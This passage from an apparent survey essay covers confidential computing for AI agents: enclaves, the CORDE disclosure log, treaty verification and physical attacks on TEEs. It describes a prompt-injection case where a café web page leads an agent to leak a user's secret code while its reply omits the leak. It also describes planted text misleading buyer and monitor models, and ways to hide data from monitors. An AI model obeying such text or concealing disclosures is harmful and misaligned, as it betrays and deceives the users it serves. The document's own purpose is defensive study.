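Errors in the model are also accidental, but the seller writes the document that the buyer's agent reads and can plant persuasive text in it. A seller who does this will aim for the full budget every time, leaving only the cap to protect the buyer. The seller's agent may not disclose as expected either, since some language models in Bottazzi and Park's tests revealed less, not more, after a passing attestation.

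### Forgetting as a commitment

In the enclave sale, the buyer's agent promises to forget, and the seller can believe the promise. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study such promises in general. They ask how games change when a player can take a hypothetical pill, called X, that erases chosen memories.

Game theorists draw a game as a tree of possible moves. Positions that a player can't tell apart when choosing a move form an information set. A player has perfect recall if all the positions in each set agree on everything the player has seen and done so far. The pill merges information sets, so the player can no longer tell apart positions that they could have distinguished by memory. It can't add knowledge or restore what the player has forgotten, and its effect doesn't depend on when the player takes it. It doesn't change anyone's payoffs, and a player who doesn't take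 it still remembers everything.

The other players see the player take the pill. Otherwise a promise to forget would be useless, because anyone could claim to have forgotten. An enclave's attestation gives the same assurance when it identifies a program that deletes its data. In the sale of an idea, a buyer who turns the idea down and takes the pill can no longer tell which idea it saw, so it can't act on it.

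Forgetting can help even a player who has nothing to hide. Suppose a pharmacist sees the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay for a dose is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A pharmacist who remembers a sale will raise the price the next day, and the customer knows it.

In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun describe, the pharmacist charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second, the price is 0.6 for a customer who bought and 0.3 for one who didn't. Only customers willing to pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day. A customer whose limit is exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 either way, by buying on the first day or by waiting for the low price on the second. So 40% of customers pay 0.9 over the two days, 30% pay 0.3 and the rest pay nothing. Average revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. (The sum printed in the paper swaps the two weights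 and would come to 0.39, but its stated total of 0.45 is correct.)

A pharmacist who takes the pill treats the customer as a stranger each day and charges 0.5. Half of all customers buy on both days, so average revenue rises to 0.5. Laussel, Long and Resende (2020) found a similar effect in *The curse of knowledge*. In their model, which has more periods, a monopolist earned more by charging everyone one price than by collecting coarse information about customers.

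Schlegel and Sun don't work out what happens to the customer. In their example, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than the pharmacist's gain. Forgetting helps the player who forgets, but it may hurt others. Something similar could happen with ideas, since Arrow observed that an existing idea does the most good when everyone can use it for free. An inventor who can sell in secret has less reason to take out a patent, which would have made the idea public.

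In another of their games, a buyer and a carpet seller haggle. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 and offers $4,000. The seller would accept $2,000 and asks $10,000. Each suspects the other may be too stubborn to ever give in, so each pretends to be stubborn and waits. In equilibrium they give in at random times, and each expects to gain only $2,000, the same as from giving in at once. An immediate deal would have given them $10,000 to share, so waiting wastes most of it.

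If the buyer takes a pill that erases how long the haggling has lasted, the buyer can't become more convinced over time that the seller is stubborn, so waiting no longer puts pressure on the buyer. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the buyer sticks to $4,000 and the seller accepts. The buyer gains $8,000 and the seller still gets $2,000, because no time is wasted. But they give the pill only to the buyer. If both agents forgot, each could hold out for its own price.

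### What deletion cannot undo

Schlegel and Sun mention acquisitions as a use for the pill, because an oil company that asks to buy a house reveals that there may be oil underneath. An enclave solves only part of this problem. It can erase the negotiation and what the agents saw, but the people who sent them still know that they met, so the owner of the house still knows which company asked to negotiate.

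The seller also has to tell the buyer something about the secret to get them interested. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programs away from dead ends. They use this example to argue against proving selected facts about a secret, but it also applies to their own design. A seller who offers to have an agent demonstrate a cheap method reveals that such a method exists, which may be all a capable rival needs to know.

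A refusal also gives the seller information. If the buyer's agent pays any price up to its limit for an idea it clearly wants, a refusal at 9 reveals that the limit is below 9. The seller can then ask for 8.5, then 8, until the agent accepts, and will get nearly everything the buyer was willing to pay. Sellers of data already negotiate over several rounds. According to *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025), providers on Amazon's data marketplace can make private offers to individual customers, and a seller whose offer is rejected can return with different terms.

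Buyers can make their refusals harder to interpret. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), a buyer who values the product highly may reject a high price to hide how much they value it, and one who values it little may reject even a low price to show this. An agent in an enclave could do the same, but every such refusal gives up a deal that would have benefited both sides. Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings for future work, so their split of 7 and 3 applies to two parties who meet once.

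Nothing makes the buyer forget an idea after a successful sale, so the buyer can resell it. Arrow noted that a single purchaser who can copy information cheaply can destroy the seller's monopoly. Using an idea productively also reveals part of it. The buyer, in turn, worries that the seller will sell the same idea again. In Schlegel and Sun's story of a spy who sells a list of names to the KGB, the buyers make the spy take the pill as well, but no real buyer can ask that of a human inventor.

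Forgetting also makes the agent worse at choosing what to buy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that looks for suitable candidates, such as patients or investments, and has to forget each unsuitable one, so it may pick the same one again. Finding the best strategy for such an agent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. This may not matter much in practice, because simpler methods found an optimal strategy for every benchmark problem listed in the paper that an exact solver had finished.

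A dishonest seller could do more damage by returning until the agent makes a mistake. Suppose an idea is worth 5, so that the right price is 3.5, and the buyer's agent has a budget of 7. If the agent mistakenly offers the full 7 in one session out of fifty, a seller who rejects every lower offer will get 7 after about fifty sessions. A person would notice the repeated pitch, but an agent that forgets every failed negotiation can't. The buyer can limit how often a seller may return, but then something outside the agent has to record who has already visited.

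## The view that every disclosure should be recorded, because some are unavoidable

Deleting a session also deletes the evidence of what left it. If a competitor launches a product based on an inventor's idea a year after a failed negotiation, the inventor can't check whether the agents sent anything out. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose recording everything that leaves the enclave. They argue that an agent can't do useful work without disclosing some information, so the owner of the data should be able to see exactly what went out, to whom and why.

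Agents often need something from outside the enclave. In the weekly audit, an agent that finds an unfamiliar dataset might search the web for its name, which discloses the name to the search engine. Agents with broader jobs send out much more information. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects.

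The provider needs some information too. It has to notice when a customer misuses the model. If the agent crashes on one record out of 10,000, the developers can hardly fix the fault without learning something about that record.

The usual safeguard is a filter, such as a fixed output format or a second model that removes identifying details. But text that passes a filter still carries information from the data, sometimes more than intended. Shiina and colleagues therefore want disclosures recorded whether or not there is a filter. The idea of allowing access and demanding a justification afterward is older, and researchers applied it to electronic health records in 2007.

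### Confine or declare

Shiina and colleagues call their rule "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data stays in the enclave unless the program first declares it by recording its exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason in a log that the user can read. Derived data includes summaries, search queries and even a fixed word that the program chose because of something in the user's prompt.

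The simplest version would send each declaration to the user and wait for an acknowledgment, but then the agent would stop whenever the user was offline. Instead, the provider runs the log and the user reads it later. Since the provider may have reason to tamper with the log, CORDE, the system the researchers built, puts it in a separate enclave from the agent. A request to an outside service then goes as follows:

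1. Before sending any data, the user's software checks the attestation of the agent's enclave and asks which log it writes to.
2. The program labels the data with the user's identity, and everything it computes from that data gets the same label. Labeled data can't go to an outside service.
3. When the agent wants to search the web, the program submits the query, the recipient and the reason to the log's enclave.
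4. The log's enclave adds the entry permanently and confirms this. Without the confirmation, the program sends nothing.
5. The program sends the recorded text to the recorded recipient, once.
6. The search results come back with the user's label, so the agent needs a new declaration before it can pass any of them on.

### How the user knows it is the right log

A provider could still cheat by starting two copies of the log program, each in a genuine enclave. In this trick, called a split view, the agent writes to the first copy and the user reads the second, which is empty. Both copies pass attestation because both run the approved program.

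CORDE prevents this by giving each log an identity. When the log's enclave starts, it generates a key pair, and every answer it gives carries a signature that traces back to the private key. The agent's enclave works with only one log's public key for as long as it runs, and it reports that key to the user in the first step. When the user later reads the log, their software checks the signatures against that key and would reject the empty copy, which would have a different key.

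Numbering the entries exposes deletions. When a user asks for their entries, the log's enclave signs the latest entry number and a fresh nonce from the user, so the provider can't replay an older, shorter list. If the signed number is 19 and the user receives only 18 entries, one is missing.

Another copy of the agent program could open saved conversations while the user is away and declare its disclosures to a different log. To prevent this, the log's enclave also holds the key to the conversations and releases it only to a copy of the approved program that writes to the same log.

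### A leaked secret

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with invented data. A user told an agent a secret reference code and asked it not to send the code to any outside service. When the user later asked for a café's opening hours, the agent followed an instruction planted in the café's web page and sent the code to an outside address. Its answer to the user mentioned only the opening hours.

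The user found the code in the log and reported the incident to the provider without revealing the code. A second agent, inside the enclave, read the saved conversation and wrote a report that traced the leak to the web page and left out the code. The program declared this report before releasing it, so the provider could also prove that it had diagnosed the fault without seeing the code.

The log entry for the leak identified the recipient only as a numbered third party and gave the reason as "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any request. The user could spot the leak only because the web address the agent had opened contained the full code.

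### What the log costs

The researchers measured how much time declarations add on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out multi-step tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran an open model with 32 billion parameters on an H100 for 723 tasks, once with declarations and once without. Declarations raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The agent made the same requests and gave the same answers both times.

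All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a log entry. When the researchers made the log fail, the program sent nothing out.

The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. An average task needed about 18.5 declarations of 43 milliseconds each, or 0.8 seconds in total. With a model ten times faster, those 0.8 seconds would still be only about 5% of the running time.

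### What a record cannot do

A record doesn't stop a leak, and the user in the demonstration found out only after the code had leaked. How much a record helps depends on the secret. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but the owner of a leaked formula can only go to court, where the log would at least be good evidence. In the sale of an idea, how valuable a secret an enclave could protect depended on the chance of detecting a breach. A log raises that chance for anything the agents send out. It doesn't help if the provider breaks into the enclave, because the stolen data never passes through the program that writes the log.

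Someone also has to read the log. At 18.5 entries per task, a person who gives an agent ten tasks a day would have 185 entries to check daily. Few people will do that, so in practice they would leave the checking to another model, which planted text could also mislead.

Even a careful reader can miss a leak. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could declare text that only it can decrypt, or hide information in harmless-looking wording. They assume that it won't, because the entries remain available for later scrutiny and the provider wants to keep its users' trust. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sells privacy, but it doesn't apply to a stranger who plants text in a web page. If the café's page had persuaded the agent to disguise the code as an ordinary search query, the log would have contained the exact query, but the user would probably not have noticed the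 leak.

The researchers also rely on the provider's concern for its reputation to keep the log from being lost. If enough of the machines that hold the log crash, its keys are lost, and users who ask for their entries get an error. They may be unable to tell whether the crash was an accident. A provider with many customers has good reason to avoid such errors, but it might accept one suspicious crash for a secret worth more than its reputation.

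The software check also has a gap. An automatic checker examined the agent's code and the libraries it calls, 41,622 elementary statements, in under eight minutes, but it did not examine vLLM, the program that runs the model. Shiina and colleagues trust that vLLM makes no outside connections. An intruder who ran code in vLLM, as one did in SGLang, NEAR AI's equivalent program, could send out a user's prompts without declaring them, unless something else blocked vLLM's network access.

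### OpenAI's limit on safety signals

Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for finding misuse across related conversations, limits what the provider can learn in the first place. OpenAI wants it to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, disguise a threat as routine research or coordinate several accounts. OpenAI also wants it to catch agents that keep acting after their users tell them to stop.

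The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate in its own systems and choose what to show OpenAI. OpenAI has said that its systems discard the data after analyzing it.

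With 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, there would be 64 possible alerts, so each could carry at most 6 bits, too little to reveal a sentence of a customer's document. But a thousand alerts could carry 6,000 bits, enough for a page of compressed notes. Shiina and colleagues point out that the limit applies to each review and that the total over repeated reviews is still an open issue. They suggest combining the two designs. CORDE would not lower the total, but it would let customers see every signal and add them up.

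OpenAI's limit has exceptions. OpenAI must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for human review. According to its developer documentation, it can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. In one arrangement, OpenAI then keeps the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. In another, for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that automated classifiers have flagged.

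The documentation also states that data sent to outside services falls under those services' retention policies. So Private Safety Processing limits what reaches OpenAI but would do nothing about the café leak, whereas CORDE records disclosures to both the provider and outsiders.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead send the signals directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to look at them. This suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It is less useful when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer then receives the warning about its own misuse.

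### When the data has two owners

CORDE labels every piece of data with a single user and blocks code that mixes two users' data. This is enough for a customer who rents a model and wants privacy from the provider. It could also work for the weekly audit if the company counts as the user and the auditor as a recipient, since the company could then read every word that reached the auditor. But it prevents two banks from comparing their lists of suspicious accounts, or a buyer's agent from setting a price based on the seller's idea and the buyer's budget. It would also hinder some safety monitoring, because finding people who coordinate several accounts requires reading those accounts together.

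Allowing mixed data would take more than a second label. Suppose the banks' agents notice a firm that appears under slightly different names on both lists, and they combine details from the two lists in a query to an outside company register. Under "confine or declare", each bank should be able to read the exact query, but then each would see some of the other's data, which the enclave was supposed to prevent. If the other bank's details were hidden, neither bank could check the whole query. Someone would also have to decide which words came from which list, which may not be clear after the agents have reasoned about both lists together.

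The banks could have another agent read the log inside the enclave and report only whether any entry broke the plan, but they would then be relying on a model's one-word answer again.

A simpler solution is to forbid outside requests whenever the data has two owners. The banks could load a copy of the company register into the enclave before the run, so the agents could look up firms without telling anyone which ones. The agents would be limited to sources the banks had thought of in advance, but only the agreed result, which both banks receive anyway, would leave the enclave.

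## The view that rivals should not rest an agreement on a sealed processor

A signed plan, an output limit and a log of disclosures all depend on the chip they run on. Skeptics argue that many people have no good reason to trust the company that made the chip or whoever keeps it in a locked room. Their argument differs for private messages, treaties between states and AI research.

### Private messages

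In an app with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal or WhatsApp, the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company that relays the message can't read it. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, call this a mathematical guarantee in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues point out in *AI Assistants* that WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have already added AI assistants to encrypted messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about a model that runs entirely on the phone, but heavier AI features need a company's server. Companies respond by putting an enclave on that server, and Portnoy and Klosowski question whether this solves the privacy problem.

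An enclave on a server has to decrypt the message, so privacy depends not only on encryption but also on the chip, the program, and whether the measurement covers everything that affects the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's prelaunch audit of WhatsApp's enclave system. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, and Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed them all. The auditors warned that any input the measurement leaves out can become a vulnerability. For example, a setting outside the measurement could change what the program does without changing its digest.

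*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post that introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says such systems are especially weak against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. At a minimum, it requires the AI to run on the user's own device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also wants users to be able to turn AI access off easily, and wants AI built into a phone's operating system to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

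Defenders of enclaves reply that end-to-end encryption has narrower uses. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* points out that such encryption is enough for storing or delivering data, but people often want a cloud provider to search or analyze the data too. An enclave at least separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. *Trustworthy privacy for AI* considers whether Apple should open its models, including those on its enclave servers, to outside developers, and concludes that this need not create much more risk than users already accept when they give apps access to their data.

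The two sides are comparing enclaves with different alternatives. An enclave improves privacy for someone who would otherwise paste a conversation into an ordinary chatbot, but reduces it for someone who would never have sent the conversation to a server. EFF's objection is therefore strong for messaging, where the user can decline the feature or run a smaller model on the phone. It is weaker for the weekly audit, because the company and the auditor have no device they both trust.

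### Why states distrust each other's chips

Rival states have no such device either. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. If the US and China agreed on a pace, each would have to check that the other was keeping to it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims states might want to check, such as claims about the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, and what people use a model for. The evidence for these claims includes model weights, code and customers' data, which no state wants to show a rival.

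In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested enclaves as one way for states to evaluate each other's models. But they warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

One reason is that anyone who has the key a chip uses to sign attestations, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a valid attestation for any program without having the chip (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The main companies that certify these keys, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are all American. China would have to believe that none of them had ever given the US government a key. The United States would have to worry that the Chinese state could attack chips in Chinese data centers for as long as it liked.

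Inspecting the chips would not rule out sabotage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a sabotage technique that adds no circuitry and changes only the traces of other elements in the silicon. Even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

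Attestation also doesn't cover other programs on the same machine. An operator could run an approved program in one enclave and a secret one in another. Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, the secret work would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. That total is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

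### Taps, digests and a guarded room

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, proposes a system that doesn't require the two states to trust any chip in common. Suppose that China is inspecting an American data center and that a customer there sends a request to a model:

1. **Network taps.** Splitters made of fused glass fiber copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. A simple device computes digests of the copy without interpreting it, so the customer's request is just part of a stream of bytes.
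2. **Signed digests.** The tap signs the digests and sends them to China. Another splitter gives the American operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the digests and check that nothing else went with them. The operator also retransmits the signal on its own equipment, so that the tap can't hide a message in the timing or the light.
3. **Records.** The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was.
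4. **Random challenges.** At any later time, China can pick digests at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to a guarded room inside its own data center. If the data is missing or gives a different digest, the operator has failed the check.
5. **Re-computation.** The room contains at least three small clusters of computers, built from different hardware and running different software. The operator trusts one, China trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each runs the declared model on the recorded request and compares the output with the recorded one. AI agents then look for forbidden uses.
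6. **Release.** The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree. If the operator has passed, China may receive nothing but the digests it asked about.

Honest re-computation has to give exactly the same output as the original run. This is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment.

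Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking them all. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which catch false reporting in 0.1% of records 96% of the time, however large the data center is. If only ten records in a million are false, 3,200 checks have a 3% chance of finding one. Repeating them every day for a month raises this to about 62%, provided the cheating continues at the same rate. Sampling is therefore better at catching a secret training run than a few forbidden requests.

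The operator could also hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data if re-computation tolerates small rounding differences. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, and exact re-computation would largely prevent the leak.

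Nobody had built the full device when the paper came out. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data center link can carry 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built devices that remove hidden signals from traffic at that speed, though not for two parties who distrust each other. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and re-computation on one rack of NVIDIA H200s. A government-funded team attacks a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing and publishes the results even when a defense fails.

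### How far this departs from an enclave

The system still needs trusted computers, but each state only has to trust its own. Even that is difficult for a computer fast enough to run a large model. Cankaya proposes that each state build a small, simple device that it can check thoroughly, and use it to send the heavy work to ordinary AI chips. Those chips don't receive the output the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't repeat it. Both states have to trust the glass splitters, one-way links and walls, but these contain no computer logic and are much easier to inspect.

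The guarded room does the same job as an enclave. Arms-control researchers have built a similar system, CIVET, for nuclear warheads. As Cankaya describes it, CIVET analyzes a warhead's radiation readings on simple, inspectable hardware and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

The main change is that the states rely on guards, physical isolation and a comparison between rivals' machines instead of a manufacturer's key. This makes a false result much harder to produce. One stolen key might be enough to fake an enclave's result, but here a cheat would have to make the rival's machine and the third party's give the same wrong answer at the same time.

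Comparing the machines' verdicts does less to protect secrecy. China's machine has to read the American operator's data unencrypted, and if it could send that data out, two sound machines beside it wouldn't stop the leak. Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A machine could be rigged to send one bit by giving a wrong verdict, because the disagreement would block the result. The states would therefore have to agree how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

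Comparing the clusters' answers also does not improve the agents' judgment. If all three clusters run the same model to look for forbidden uses, text that misleads the model on one cluster will lead all three to give the same wrong answer.

Cankaya would eventually like to replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs, so the rival's machine would never read the data. One existing system took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,200 checks would take about 30 days on one chip, or one day on 30 chips. A state could afford that, though the leading models are much larger. A proof that the model ran correctly would still not show whether the customer was doing something forbidden.

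### Publishing the research instead

AI 2040, a scenario with detailed policy proposals, proposes that the United States and China publish most of their AI research. In its main plan, the two countries agree to limit the pace of AI development and check each other's data centers. The scenario compares three ways of handling what happens inside the research sites. In all three, finished model weights can still move to the secure data centers that serve customers.

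| Regime | What else can leave the research site | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, which the public can see immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both sides have approved, and researchers going home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, since researchers and auditors have to stay on site | 14% |

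The team calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. Even full publication doesn't leak all algorithmic progress, partly because some of it comes from large datasets that would stay inside. If the estimates are right, filtering protects only another 20% of that progress, because researchers who go home remember what they worked on. The approved reports could also contain hidden pieces of the model weights.

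The team's main argument is that if the research is public, academics, rival companies and anyone else can look for mistakes, and a cheat can't predict what they will look for. Under filtering, a company that wants to cheat has to outwit only a small group of overworked auditors, and government officials who want a second opinion have to ask people at the companies they regulate, since few others know the details. Publication would also give companies less reason to race for a better algorithm, because competitors could copy it at once.

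The team acknowledges that publication has drawbacks. Leaked algorithms would help secret projects, and companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. The team considers bad regulation the greater danger, and would deal with the leaks mainly by limiting the development of new algorithms.

Even this plan needs a sealed database, which would hold the model weights and some of the training data and which no human could read directly. To make theft harder, the team would limit the research site's total output to the public to about 1 megabyte per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 11.6 days to send at that rate, so the limit alone wouldn't stop a patient thief. But the site would also auction its outgoing capacity and publish a copy of everything it sent. A thief who could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic would need more than three years to take the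 same model.

The limit would still let out about 4.8 trillion bits a week, compared with one bit for the weekly audit. That is reasonable for research the public is supposed to read, but publication can't replace an enclave when the data includes customers' conversations or two banks' lists of suspicious accounts. The people in those records would lose the privacy the arrangement is meant to protect.

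### How much assurance is enough

Gloria Z agrees with much of the skeptics' case but thinks most of the flaws in enclaves can be fixed. Companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws. An outside auditor could use the same attestations as a customer, and could check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance. Public logs would help, and Miller describes logs that preserve attestations and code changes so that an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day.

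The manufacturers' keys are harder to deal with. Gloria Z puts some hope in security chips with published designs, a few of which are already in commercial products. A rival can check a published design for mistakes but can't tell from it whether the factory followed it, and factories and supply chains remain largely closed to outsiders.

Some researchers are optimistic even about treaties. An article in Lawfare argues that computing on private data without revealing it could let the United States and China check each other's compliance while keeping their own secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines specialized monitoring hardware with a data center that both sides have verified and that can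 run private computations. This setup is closer to Cankaya's guarded room than to an enclave someone can rent today.

How good the protection has to be depends on what someone could gain by breaking it. Cankaya relies on deterrence, as does the earlier limit on how valuable a secret an enclave can protect. The chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, has to exceed the expected gain. If a company could gain $100 million by cheating in an audit and would lose $10 billion if caught, a detection chance of just over 1% would deter it. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might value it almost as highly as it feared any penalty, in which case only near-certain detection would deter it.

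This is a good reply for two companies that want to compare their accounts, since neither is likely to have a chipmaker's key or an intelligence agency. It is weaker for states. Even for companies, it depends on someone noticing a broken enclave, which a forged attestation is designed to prevent.

States could still use enclaves alongside other checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six kinds of check: security features built into chips (including enclaves), network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They expect that states could get around the technical checks until much more research is done, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. With all six in place, a state that had stolen a chipmaker's key would still have to evade the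 taps and sensors and keep its own engineers quiet.

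## Whether the enclave holds against whoever controls the machine

The owner of the machine that runs an enclave may be the party with the most to gain from opening it. If the AI company hosts its own weekly audit, it already has the records, so it would gain more from faking an attestation than from spying. It could then pass off a program that always answers "no" as the approved one. If the auditor hosts the audit, the auditor might try to read the company's records from the machine's memory. A buyer who hosts the sale of an idea could read the idea and then turn it down.

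In 2025 and 2026, researchers read enclaves' memory and faked attestations on servers with Intel and AMD chips. One of the devices they used cost less than $50. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, which found that 18% of organizations already used enclaves in production and another 57% were testing them.

### What both sides have to trust

Suppose the agents run on a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Both sides then have to trust:

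- the two chipmakers, to have built what they describe
- the keys that the chips use to sign attestations, and the keys that the makers use to certify them
- the firmware, which is the low-level code that starts the chips and runs their security functions
- the GPU, which has to process the data unencrypted
- the connection between the processor and the GPU, which the host could tap

Secure enclaves aren't supposed to require trust in the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, or in the BIOS, which starts the server. The host controls both.

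A mistake in any item on the list can undo the protection the others provide. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, a kind of firmware inside the processor. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this allowed malicious microcode to be loaded on machines that ran AMD's enclaves.

### Attacks that need physical access

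A server's memory modules are separate from its processor, and anyone with physical access to the machine can unplug them, so the processor encrypts what it writes to them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory. To protect as much as a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a weaker form of encryption.

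The memory encryption has two weaknesses. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. The processor also can't check whether the data is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line remains and still looks valid.

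Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module. The table lists the four main attacks. The costs of the first two devices come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and the 45-minute figure for WireTap comes from SC Media.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
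|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory; faked AMD attestations |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | about $1,000 | A machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |
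| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | Read and changed TDX memory; faked TDX attestations |

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's main software, which a malicious host already has.

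The stolen keys are the most serious result for the audit. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could use it to sign an attestation for any program, running on any processor, with no enclave at all. An attacker could therefore buy a server of the same type, extract its key, and use it to answer the auditor's challenge from an ordinary computer, without touching the machine that the two sides agreed on. The answer would pass all the auditor's checks. The researchers demonstrated this kind of forgery on working systems, including BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem that handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator there could extract secrets and trade on them undetected.

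DDRop works without a stolen key. It lets the host change the measurement recorded for a program, so the chip signs a false statement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers could also copy a victim's memory and then restore everything they had altered, leaving the victim no sign of tampering.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the protection their enclaves offer. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 document that already excluded such attacks, and did not plan to list the two as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applied the same position to the company's newer server chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

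The makers' position is consistent, but it doesn't protect the audit from whoever runs the data center. They assume that this operator keeps attackers away from the servers, yet many customers use enclaves because they don't trust the operator. If the AI company hosts the audit, it would be responsible for protecting the servers from itself. Some guidance still overlooks this problem. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

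Intel recommended a stronger memory setting, available on its recent chips, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would stop a host from tampering with someone else's enclave but not from faking the attestation of its own enclave. The setting would therefore help a customer who wants to keep data from a cloud provider, but do little for an auditor who suspects the host of running the wrong program.

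### Attacks that need only the host's software

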